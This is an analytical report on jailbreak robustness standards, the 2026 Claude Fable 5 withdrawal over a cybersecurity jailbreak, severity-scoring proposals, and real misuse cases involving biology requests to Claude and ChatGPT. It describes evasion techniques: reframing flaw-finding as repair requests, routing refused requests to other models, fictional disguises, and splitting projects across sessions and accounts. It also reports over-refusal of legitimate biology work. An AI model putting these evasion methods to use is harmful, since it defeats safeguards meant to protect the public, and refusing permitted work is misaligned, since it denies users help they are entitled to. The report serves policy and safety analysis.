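FAR.AI based a proposed rule, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, on its test. Under version 1.0, a developer should deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds in the test reliably gets usable help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. A model that fails the standard lacks protections that competitors already use, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitors that read the model's reasoning, and activation probes, though a model that meets it may still be insecure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems,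 or use it to decide which models to test more closely.

One advantage of a low bar is that companies can't easily object that it demands unsolved research. Another is that the pool of combinations is so large that a tester can draw new ones each time instead of reusing prompts a developer has already trained against. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* goes too far in concluding that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology". Timm and colleagues themselves attribute the strongest results to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, and Davies's team had still broken every model it tried.

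The wording would also be hard to enforce. "Reasonable", "reliably" and "readily discoverable" all need numbers before a regulator could apply them. Suppose the rule were that 1,000 random combinations must produce no universal jailbreak. A model on which one combination in a thousand works would pass

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of the time by luck, and could fail when someone repeated the test. A model on which every technique worked for 60% of requests would normally pass, although its users could get most of what they wanted by asking again in another way.

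Grading each jailbreak by severity would avoid some of these difficulties. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a November proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The proposal would rate a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the user, how many kinds of request it works on and how easy it is to use, much as security teams already rate software flaws. The 60% technique would receive a rating instead of being left out for falling below a threshold. FAR.AI's grader could not rate the capability gain, because it doesn't check whether an answer is correct. FAR.AI plans to add more measurement of capability in later versions.

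A purchasing rule based on the current standard would also need to limit false positives, or a company could meet the rule most easily by blocking whole subjects.

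## Claude Fable 5: a withdrawal over one jailbreak, and biology blocked at launch

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic's most capable public model offline over a single jailbreak. Companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. This one concerned flaws in software, not CBRN weapons. Anthropic had been far more cautious with biology, blocking almost every question, including harmless ones.

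### From release to recall

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and when its classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software.

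Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, soon found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House about it by phone. It was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willison, whose script was querying Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 that evening.

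The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks Commerce most likely relied on its power to impose an export licence requirement by letter, without the public consultation that a new rule needs. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The order was the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

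On June 26, after two weeks of talks, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. The group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier.

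### A repair that reveals a flaw

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, gives the fullest account of Amazon's findings in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and was not paid. Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but repaired it when the researchers asked for that instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

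The model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker can use a list of repairs to find weaknesses in the unrepaired version. Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only test scripts, but the two descriptions may overlap, because one way to test a repair is to try the attack it is supposed to stop.

### The case for the order

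The government was worried about the abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards. Anyone who fully bypassed the safeguards would have had the abilities of Mythos, which could find several flaws in a system and chain them into an attack without human help. Mythos was also the first model to complete both simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute used to test hacking ability. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

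David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly defended the order. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks argued that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

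Officials made a stronger claim in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Several sources also said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

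An official with only a few hours to decide could reasonably have been cautious. A technique that works on easy flaws may also work on hard ones, and finding out takes time. A few days offline costs the developer money and inconveniences its users, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power company.

This argument supports a short pause better than a ban with no published conditions for lifting it. The claim that the workaround gave access to the model's full abilities would, if true, justify much stronger restrictions, but officials gave no public evidence for it, and it conflicts with Moussouris's account and Anthropic's tests.

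The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, without giving details, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic was willing to fix the model but not to withdraw it.

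Some critics suspected a political motive. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner asking whether "objective national security concerns" were really behind the order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the abilities themselves were too dangerous to export, though it doesn't prove bad faith.

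### The case against it

Anthropic's main reply was that the jailbreak gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit only one of the flaws, and all eight other models that Anthropic lists could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

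About 100 security professionals made a similar point in an open letter. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and weaponising flaws, and that defenders needed the best tools available. Anthropic also warned that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, almost no company could release a new one.

The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that Amazon's demonstration was harmless, but weaker evidence that the technique is. Known and planted flaws are often easy to find, and a test that every model passes cannot show how much more the best one could find. A better test would use the same technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find and count how many Fable 5 reveals. Neither Anthropic nor the government described such a test when explaining its position.

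Anthropic says that governments, private organisations and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. It also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

But the UK institute had come close to finding a universal jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports, citing Anthropic's safety document for Fable 5, that the institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. At launch, Anthropic described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak. In its June 12 statement, the company said only that no tester had found one.

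Moussouris objected to calling Amazon's technique a bypass. Defenders routinely ask a model to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and Moussouris considers this the most valuable thing AI can do for them. On this view, the model complied because the requests were defensive, and nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Moussouris had seen a similar problem with an international export agreement, whose 2013 rules on "intrusion software" were so broad that they also covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks. Moussouris was part of the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions.

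Later events partly supported this prediction. Anthropic was able to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris predicted. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would work against someone who changed the approach.

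The repair also did little to keep this help from attackers. When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says can find the same flaws. This makes sense if the aim is to protect only the abilities unique to Fable 5, but as a response to the government's complaint, it mostly changed which model answers.

Moussouris is right that the wording of a request often does not show whether it is defensive. A programmer repairing a company's code and a thief studying stolen code can send the same message, so a developer has to consider who is asking or how much help the answer gives.

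### The safety margin

Anthropic says the Amazon technique got past its classifiers only for requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution. The classifiers let a request through only if it looks clearly safe, so they also block many that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra range of blocked requests the *safety margin*, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

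Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and requests with a true score of 70 or more are dangerous. If the classifier blocks scores of 70 and above, a disguise that lowers scores by 15 points lets through a request with a true score of 80, because it now scores 65. If the classifier blocks scores of 40 and above, it still blocks that request, and the disguise only lets through safe requests with true scores between 40 and 55. An attacker would have to lower a dangerous request's score by more than 30 points to get it through.

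This protection also blocks honest users, since the classifier now stops every request that scores between 40 and 70, although none is dangerous. It also depends on disguises lowering scores by only a limited amount. A disguise that completely hides a request's meaning could lower its score from 90 to 10, below both thresholds.

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders.
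- High-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits. Professionals do this to test systems, but Fable 5 blocks it until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users.
- Low-risk dual-use work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large share of them as part of the safety margin.
- Benign work, such as debugging or repairing simple or already identified flaws.

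Amazon's technique falls close to the line between the last two. Its researchers asked for repairs, which are usually benign, but the model had to find the flaws first. Anthropic wants to block only the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would miss. This aim is sensible but difficult to achieve with a classifier, which may have to judge how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

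Anthropic calls a jailbreak *minor* if it reaches only into the safety margin or slightly beyond, and ranks it below harmful narrow jailbreaks and universal ones. By June 30, Anthropic considered all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 minor.

Universal jailbreaks are a practical problem for other models too. According to CNAS, the UK institute found one for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 after six hours. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that another was used to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, for which FAR.AI's random search had found none. The government did not respond to the GPT-5.5 finding with export controls, although a universal jailbreak is normally much worse than a narrow one. GPT-5.5 was less capable at hacking than Mythos, which might justify treating it somewhat differently, but officials had no common scale for comparing the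 two cases.

### Scoring a jailbreak

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of such a scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is only informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers add up scores for four things:

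- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A top score means that it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
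- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted tester keeps secret gets 0.

If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. For example, they might raise it if one output is very dangerous by itself or if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness.

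Consider two invented jailbreaks. The first is a simple wording, already public, that makes a model point out old flaws in many websites. Free scanners find the same flaws. The second took a private team four months to develop. It makes a model find serious new flaws in many kinds of software, which no other tool can do, but a skilled user needs several tries each time, and the team has told only the developer. Capability gain has a top score of 4. If the other three also run from 0 to 4, the scores might be:

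| | Public wording, old flaws | Secret technique, new flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 |
| Breadth | Not scored | 4 |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | 2 |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 0 |
| **Total** | **0 (CJS-0)** | **10 out of 16** |

The public jailbreak is easier to use and far more widely known, but it is harmless because it gives users nothing that the free scanners don't. Publishing the secret technique would raise its discoverability to 4 and its total to 14, even though the technique would be unchanged.

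Capability gain can also change over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that found the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner detects it.

Adding the scores can rank a jailbreak that gives little help above one that could do more damage. A third jailbreak that gives only slight help (1) but is broad, easy and public (4 each) would total 13, compared with 10 for the secret technique. That ranking makes sense for predicting which one people are likely to use this week, but less sense for estimating how much damage each could do, since many people with slight help may still do less harm than one group with a new way into a power grid. The rule that lets reviewers raise a level helps, but it leaves the hardest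 cases to their judgement.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would be CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic had thus helped write a scale on which the jailbreak that led the government to restrict its model scores zero. The scale is still reasonable, because extra capability is what matters to a victim. However, an official who believed that the jailbreak unlocked the model's full abilities would give it a high score for capability gain. The scale would have made clear which fact the two sides disagreed about, but someone would still have had to test it.

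CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency do this testing. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and match the government's response to the risk. CNAS's four criteria are similar to Anthropic's, but they include *depth*, which Anthropic's draft does not score separately. Depth is whether a jailbreak works for one reply, a conversation or a long task in which the model acts as an agent. It matters in cybersecurity, where an attack may take many steps.

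The July draft does not seem to have become a final standard. In November, Ferreira described a system from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The system uses similar criteria and may have developed from the draft, but it is also a proposal.

### Almost all biology blocked

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. By the launch of Fable 5, the company no longer believed this was enough, because it was concerned about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at practical scientific work. Anthropic says Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

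Biology requests are also hard to sort by purpose. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. A capable attacker can therefore describe dangerous work as ordinary research. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes.

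Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology blocked and passed those questions to Opus 4.8, rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. The early release was clearly better for a programmer or a lawyer. In early data, more than 95% of sessions never switched to the weaker model, but that average covers all users and doesn't show how often doctors or biology students were switched.

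Passing a question to a weaker model is better for these users than a refusal, because they still get an answer. It also limits what an attacker gains, provided the weaker model is less capable in biology. One disadvantage is that Fable 5 notifies users when it switches, so an attacker can see which attempts failed, though they would probably learn the same from a refusal.

The August rewrite of the classifier's rules cut these switches by about 85%. If the new rules are right, roughly that share of the original blocks was unnecessary. Fable 5 now explains laboratory results, symptoms and school biology, and gives health professionals more help with clinical work.

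Scientists gained much less from the rewrite. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no figure for how much the classifier misses. The miss rate matters because a classifier that only has to recognise the subject, like OpenAI's topic check, is probably harder to fool than one that has to judge harm. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July, under the broader block, so the model's good result in biology may not hold under the current one.

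### Access for verified scientists

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer some professionals less restricted models, which lets the companies consider who is asking as well as what they ask.

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic planned to let a small number of researchers use it without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. It has since introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with less restrictive biology safeguards. In November, Anthropic again released a public version, Fable 5.2, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and a restricted version, Mythos 5.2, which organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use.

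In 2025, OpenAI announced a special access programme for life-science research with GPT-5, to give vetted institutions a less restricted model. Under its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak Blue, GPT-6 Astra writes most of the proof-of-concept exploits that its standard safeguards almost always block. A difference that large can determine whether the model is useful to a professional at all.

Verification has its own weaknesses. An attacker can steal a verified scientist's account, and a few verified scientists may themselves be dangerous and would be better able than a novice to use what the model tells them. Checks based on institutions also favour people at large, well-known organisations, so a small company or a laboratory in a poorer country may wait longer for access. A developer can reduce the first two risks by continuing to monitor verified accounts and by removing only the safeguards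 that a person's work requires, as Anthropic planned to do for biologists.

Moussouris, who wants much broader access for defenders, argued in a July post that oversensitive safeguards slow defenders down while flaws remain in the software and attackers keep working. This argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where defenders can often repair a flaw within days of finding it, and weaker in biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

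Better identity checks might also have made the June order less disruptive. Anthropic shut out American users only because it could not tell them apart from foreign ones, so better checks could have let most Americans keep their access. The order would still have cut off everyone abroad and many of the company's own researchers.

### What the law requires

None of the main rules sets a numerical standard for jailbreak robustness, such as a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of hours a model must withstand expert attack.

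The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring robustness directly. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them against adversarial attacks and reduce serious risks. A 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust against jailbreaks and retraining. The code lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable, so two companies could both follow it with very different levels of protection.

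California's SB 53, also from 2025, is mainly about transparency. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, though a jailbreak that has not led to serious harm would not normally count as one. The law could penalise a company for breaking its own promises about jailbreaks, but it doesn't specify what those promises must be.

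The US executive order of June 2, 2026, on AI innovation and security, set up a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities. Sources described Fable 5 as the order's first test case, but officials used export law to restrict the model, which suggests that the order gave them no direct power to do so. Neither officials nor Anthropic cited a required level of robustness. Four weeks after the order, Anthropic wrote that governments still had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. The company's promises to give officials early access to new models and to report serious jailbreaks are voluntary.

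Export law is a poor substitute for a safety standard. Rozenshtein calls the Commerce Department's letter "standardless" and doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to that kind of use. The act would make orders like the one in June easier to defend in court, but it would not set a standard for how robust a model has to be.

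Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary or political decisions. Anthropic and the administration therefore agreed that the government should sometimes be able to stop a release, but disagreed about the evidence and the procedure, which a law could set out in advance.

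None of the major frontier AI bills in Congress had become law by early December 2026. One US proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would give federal agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as they already do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Independent examiners would check that companies had the required safeguards. The agencies would still have to decide how much effort a jailbreak should take at each level, and how many harmless requests a company may block to achieve that.

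## Real users who sought biological help in 2026

Most evidence about jailbreaks comes from people paid or invited to attack a model. Two accounts published in 2026 describe what real users asked for. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported on people who had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and in September, Anthropic published five biology cases from its own service. Anthropic describes no conventional jailbreak in any of the five, and at least one of the ChatGPT users got instructions simply by asking.

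### Five research projects on Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people in the biology cases were working scientists who got around Anthropic's restrictions on where Claude can be used. Anthropic withholds their names, institutions and countries.

| User | Help sought | What Claude did |
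|---|---|---|
| Virologists on a reseller's platform | A grant application for work that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous | Classifiers blocked the application, but Claude later edited research documents |
| Bird flu researcher | Study design, data analysis and writing | Two of Anthropic's weakest models helped for weeks |
| Customer of another reseller | A grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour |
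| Venom researcher | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to design new ones | Helped, largely unimpeded |
| Toxin researcher | Computer redesign of toxins and progress reports for a national programme | Helped, largely unimpeded |

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked the grant application. The classifier had stopped every exchange, but Anthropic still investigated because the applicants, who appeared to be civilians, planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with civilian or military ties. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model instead. This gives at least one real example to support FAR.AI's argument that a determined user will go to the weakest provider.

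In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says its classifiers would have blocked this work on stronger models. It estimates that the help from these weaker models was mainly clerical, but the help included designing studies and deciding which experiments to prioritise, which sounds like more than clerical work. The plan was at a very early stage.

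The classifiers let the last three projects through by design, because they are meant to stop novices from making known weapons. The poxvirus application explicitly aimed to weaken a virus, and the venom and toxin projects mostly described medical goals. Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for evading its regional restrictions, which are much easier to enforce than a judgement about what someone intends to do with a molecule.

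### What Anthropic could not establish

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Scientists doing dual-use work might not know its final purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

The company relied on circumstantial signs, including the military institute in the first case and the toxin researcher's instruction to Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports. That instruction is suspicious, but scientists also keep unpublished work vague for ordinary reasons, such as competition.

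A hidden location is much weaker evidence. A scientist in a country where Claude is unavailable has to hide their location to use Claude for anything, including cancer research. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Outsiders can't check these judgements, because Anthropic published neither the conversations nor the names. The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* suggests more blocking than took place, since Claude gave substantial help in at least three cases. Anthropic more carefully concludes that the cases are evidence that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls to do dual-use work, not that Claude is bringing biological threats closer.

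All five of Anthropic's cases involve trained scientists. However, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought AI's chief threat was that it lowers the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. The uplift trials with novices provide little evidence about trained scientists.

### Hundreds of questions to ChatGPT

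The users in the Journal's investigation are closer to the novice that OpenAI has in mind. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the investigation, which found that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. The Journal's sources included current and former employees of the major AI companies.

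Some answers were detailed enough for a high-school student to follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate". Their judgment is better evidence than an automated grader's score because they could tell whether the instructions were right, but the account of it is second-hand, from unnamed people familiar with the review.

"Hundreds" is the number of people who asked, whether or not they got a dangerous answer. 이 (2026) reports in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술*, an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, that the replies varied between users and that the exact number of cases is not public. The figure also leaves out anyone OpenAI failed to notice. 이 notes that the users may have been preparing a crime or only testing how the chatbot would respond.

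Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian account of the investigation, describes a user who asked for a recipe for a highly toxic substance, got thorough instructions, and then expressed a wish to kill their parents.

OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. US law didn't require it to, and the company told the Journal that it refers such requests to the police when it considers them a credible, real-world danger. Not reporting the threat to the parents is hard to reconcile with that policy, unless OpenAI had reason to think the threat was not serious.

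The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it might help people with little education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic replies after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because that would block health researchers.

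According to Pearl, OpenAI responded that it trains its models to decline harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. The bans support the last claim, but OpenAI issued them after ChatGPT had answered. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. That is plausible for many poisons, but less plausible for a novice who needs help with a failed experiment.

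### How many were jailbreaks

Neither account gives enough detail for a full count. Anthropic's five cases all look like ordinary scientific work with a plausible purpose. The first case comes closest to a jailbreak, since the virologists' later documents emphasised the functions their virus would lose more than those it would gain. Anthropic also mentions attempts to evade its classifiers, but in its clearest example the platform sent blocked requests elsewhere, which left Claude's safeguards intact.

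The ChatGPT cases are more mixed. Some users reportedly disguised their requests with a fictional story, a technique OpenAI has reportedly since blocked. The user who wrote about killing their parents apparently needed no disguise. That request also had no plausible legitimate purpose, so the safeguards failed to stop an openly dangerous request. Nobody has published how many of the hundreds of cases involved a disguise.

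Jailbreaks may be common even though few are known, because one that works well may also escape the developer's notice. The Decoder mentions a study that found terrorist groups using every major chatbot and jailbreaking them when necessary. But a system that stopped every jailbreak would still have let through most of the work that Anthropic describes.

### What one conversation leaves out

A jailbreak hides a restricted request in the text, so a better classifier might find it. When a virologist openly asks for help with an experiment, the text may contain nothing hidden, and the risk depends on what the virologist will do with the result.

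Bayes' rule makes this precise. After reading a message, the odds that its sender has a harmful purpose are

new odds = old odds × P(message | harmful purpose) / P(message | honest purpose).

If harmful and honest researchers send the same message equally often, the message doesn't change the odds that its sender is harmful. A more powerful classifier can't help, because the text contains no information about the sender's purpose. The developer can still block the whole subject, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but that blocks honest researchers too.

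Splitting a project into harmless-looking questions makes the problem harder, because no single conversation shows even what the project is. Suppose one user in a million has a harmful project that needs ten answers, and that each question is three times as common among such users as among honest ones. A classifier that sees one question raises the odds to about three in a million, which is far too low to justify blocking anything. If the ten questions are independent pieces of evidence, a system that sees all of them multiplies the odds by

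3¹⁰ = 59,049,

and the probability of a harmful purpose rises to almost 6%. If the user spreads the questions evenly over five accounts, the odds for each account are only nine in a million.

Even 6% is probably too high for a scientist, because the calculation treats the ten questions as independent. An honest virologist may ask all ten for one ordinary project, in which case the whole set may be little more suspicious than the first question.

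Anthropic's clearest examples of projects split across sessions come from outside biology. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was developing malware, but Anthropic says its safeguards worked less consistently once the user divided the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. A group in northern Yemen split the development of missile guidance software across many sessions and hid its purpose. The safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and the group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group deployed a working weapon.

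### Following the account

Developers can recover some of the missing information by looking at a user's whole history. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes a mix of automated detection and human review. *Risky Business*, an article from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI automatically flagged conversations about biology and had human experts watch for violations. The company could suspend accounts or, in extreme cases, contact the police.

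One way to combine the evidence is an account-level risk score. In the example above, each question could add a point to the account, so that ten points stand for a 59,049-fold increase in the odds. Other signs, such as repeated blocks or links to a banned account, could add more points, and a verified employer could subtract some. A developer can then respond in proportion to the score:

- At a low score, the account gets stricter refusals, like those OpenAI can turn on in GPT-6 Astra. A mistake costs an honest user some dual-use answers but not the account.
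- At a higher score, a person reads the conversations. A reviewer can consider things that a classifier would struggle with, such as why a civilian grant names a military institute.
- If the reviewer finds a serious violation, the developer bans the account.

When OpenAI bans an account, it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones, according to its *Our commitment to community safety*, which is mainly about violence. Users can appeal a ban.

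Bans did not keep the operator away for long in Anthropic's first case. In May the company banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' location, and warned governments and other affected AI companies. The platform's operator returned within days, and within weeks was running development from new subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic found that Claude had then written much of the code that diverted blocked biology requests to more permissive models. The operator had presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals, so the request looked harmless.

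### Stored conversations and shared warnings

None of this works if the developer keeps no record. Some business customers buy *zero data retention*, which means the provider doesn't store their exchanges. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. The platform in Anthropic's first case used such a service to hide the content of its traffic, and its customers kept reaching Claude through it after the bans.

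How long a developer keeps conversations also affects how much evidence a reviewer has. If someone spreads ten questions evenly over six months and the developer deletes conversations after 30 days, a reviewer will see only one or two of the questions at a time. In the example, one or two questions raise the odds threefold or ninefold, while all ten raise them 59,049-fold.

A user can also spread a project over several companies, each of which sees only its own part. The first platform already did something similar by using a competitor for requests that Claude was likely to refuse. The only direct remedy is for companies to share information, and Anthropic says it gave its findings to the AI companies affected. But if companies shared everything they found merely suspicious, they would expose many innocent users to several companies at once.

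Congress may also require reports to the government. According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including biological and chemical threats. They would have to report the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours. One user's question might not count as an incident, but a duty to report only successful attacks would apply too late to prevent them.

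### The cost to everyone else

Watching for the few users with a harmful purpose means reading many other people's conversations. If reviewers look at every account with a 6% chance of a harmful purpose, they will read the histories of about 16 honest people for each harmful user. Those histories may contain medical problems, unpublished research or private confessions. Keeping them for longer also increases the amount of data that hackers could steal or courts could demand.

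OpenAI responds that its monitoring follows its privacy policy, that reviewers can dismiss low-risk flags, and that users can appeal against a ban. An appeal can restore an account, but the user's private messages will already have been read. Anthropic says that verifying legitimate users will require signals from accounts and institutions, and that detecting misuse will require the "rudimentary observability" that stored data provides. It also argues in its report that researchers inadvertently reveal secrets to Claude that are valuable for defence, and that AI companies can see activity that governments cannot. This may be true, but it also means that a company could pass an honest scientist's unpublished work to a government because it resembled something dangerous.

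Mistaken refusals also affect mostly scientists. Digi.no reports that Claude refused to answer questions containing the word "pathogen" from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during an outbreak. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a self-described researcher complains that the biology filters react to certain words regardless of what the question means. The researcher pays for ChatGPT personally because their university has no budget for it, and asks OpenAI to accept individual proof of identity. This is one person's complaint, but it illustrates a drawback of access schemes built around institutions.

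The developers' main response is verified access. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a biology model, GPT-Rosalind, and a programme for trusted developers working on biodefence. Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because no classifier can allow all beneficial work and stop all harmful work.

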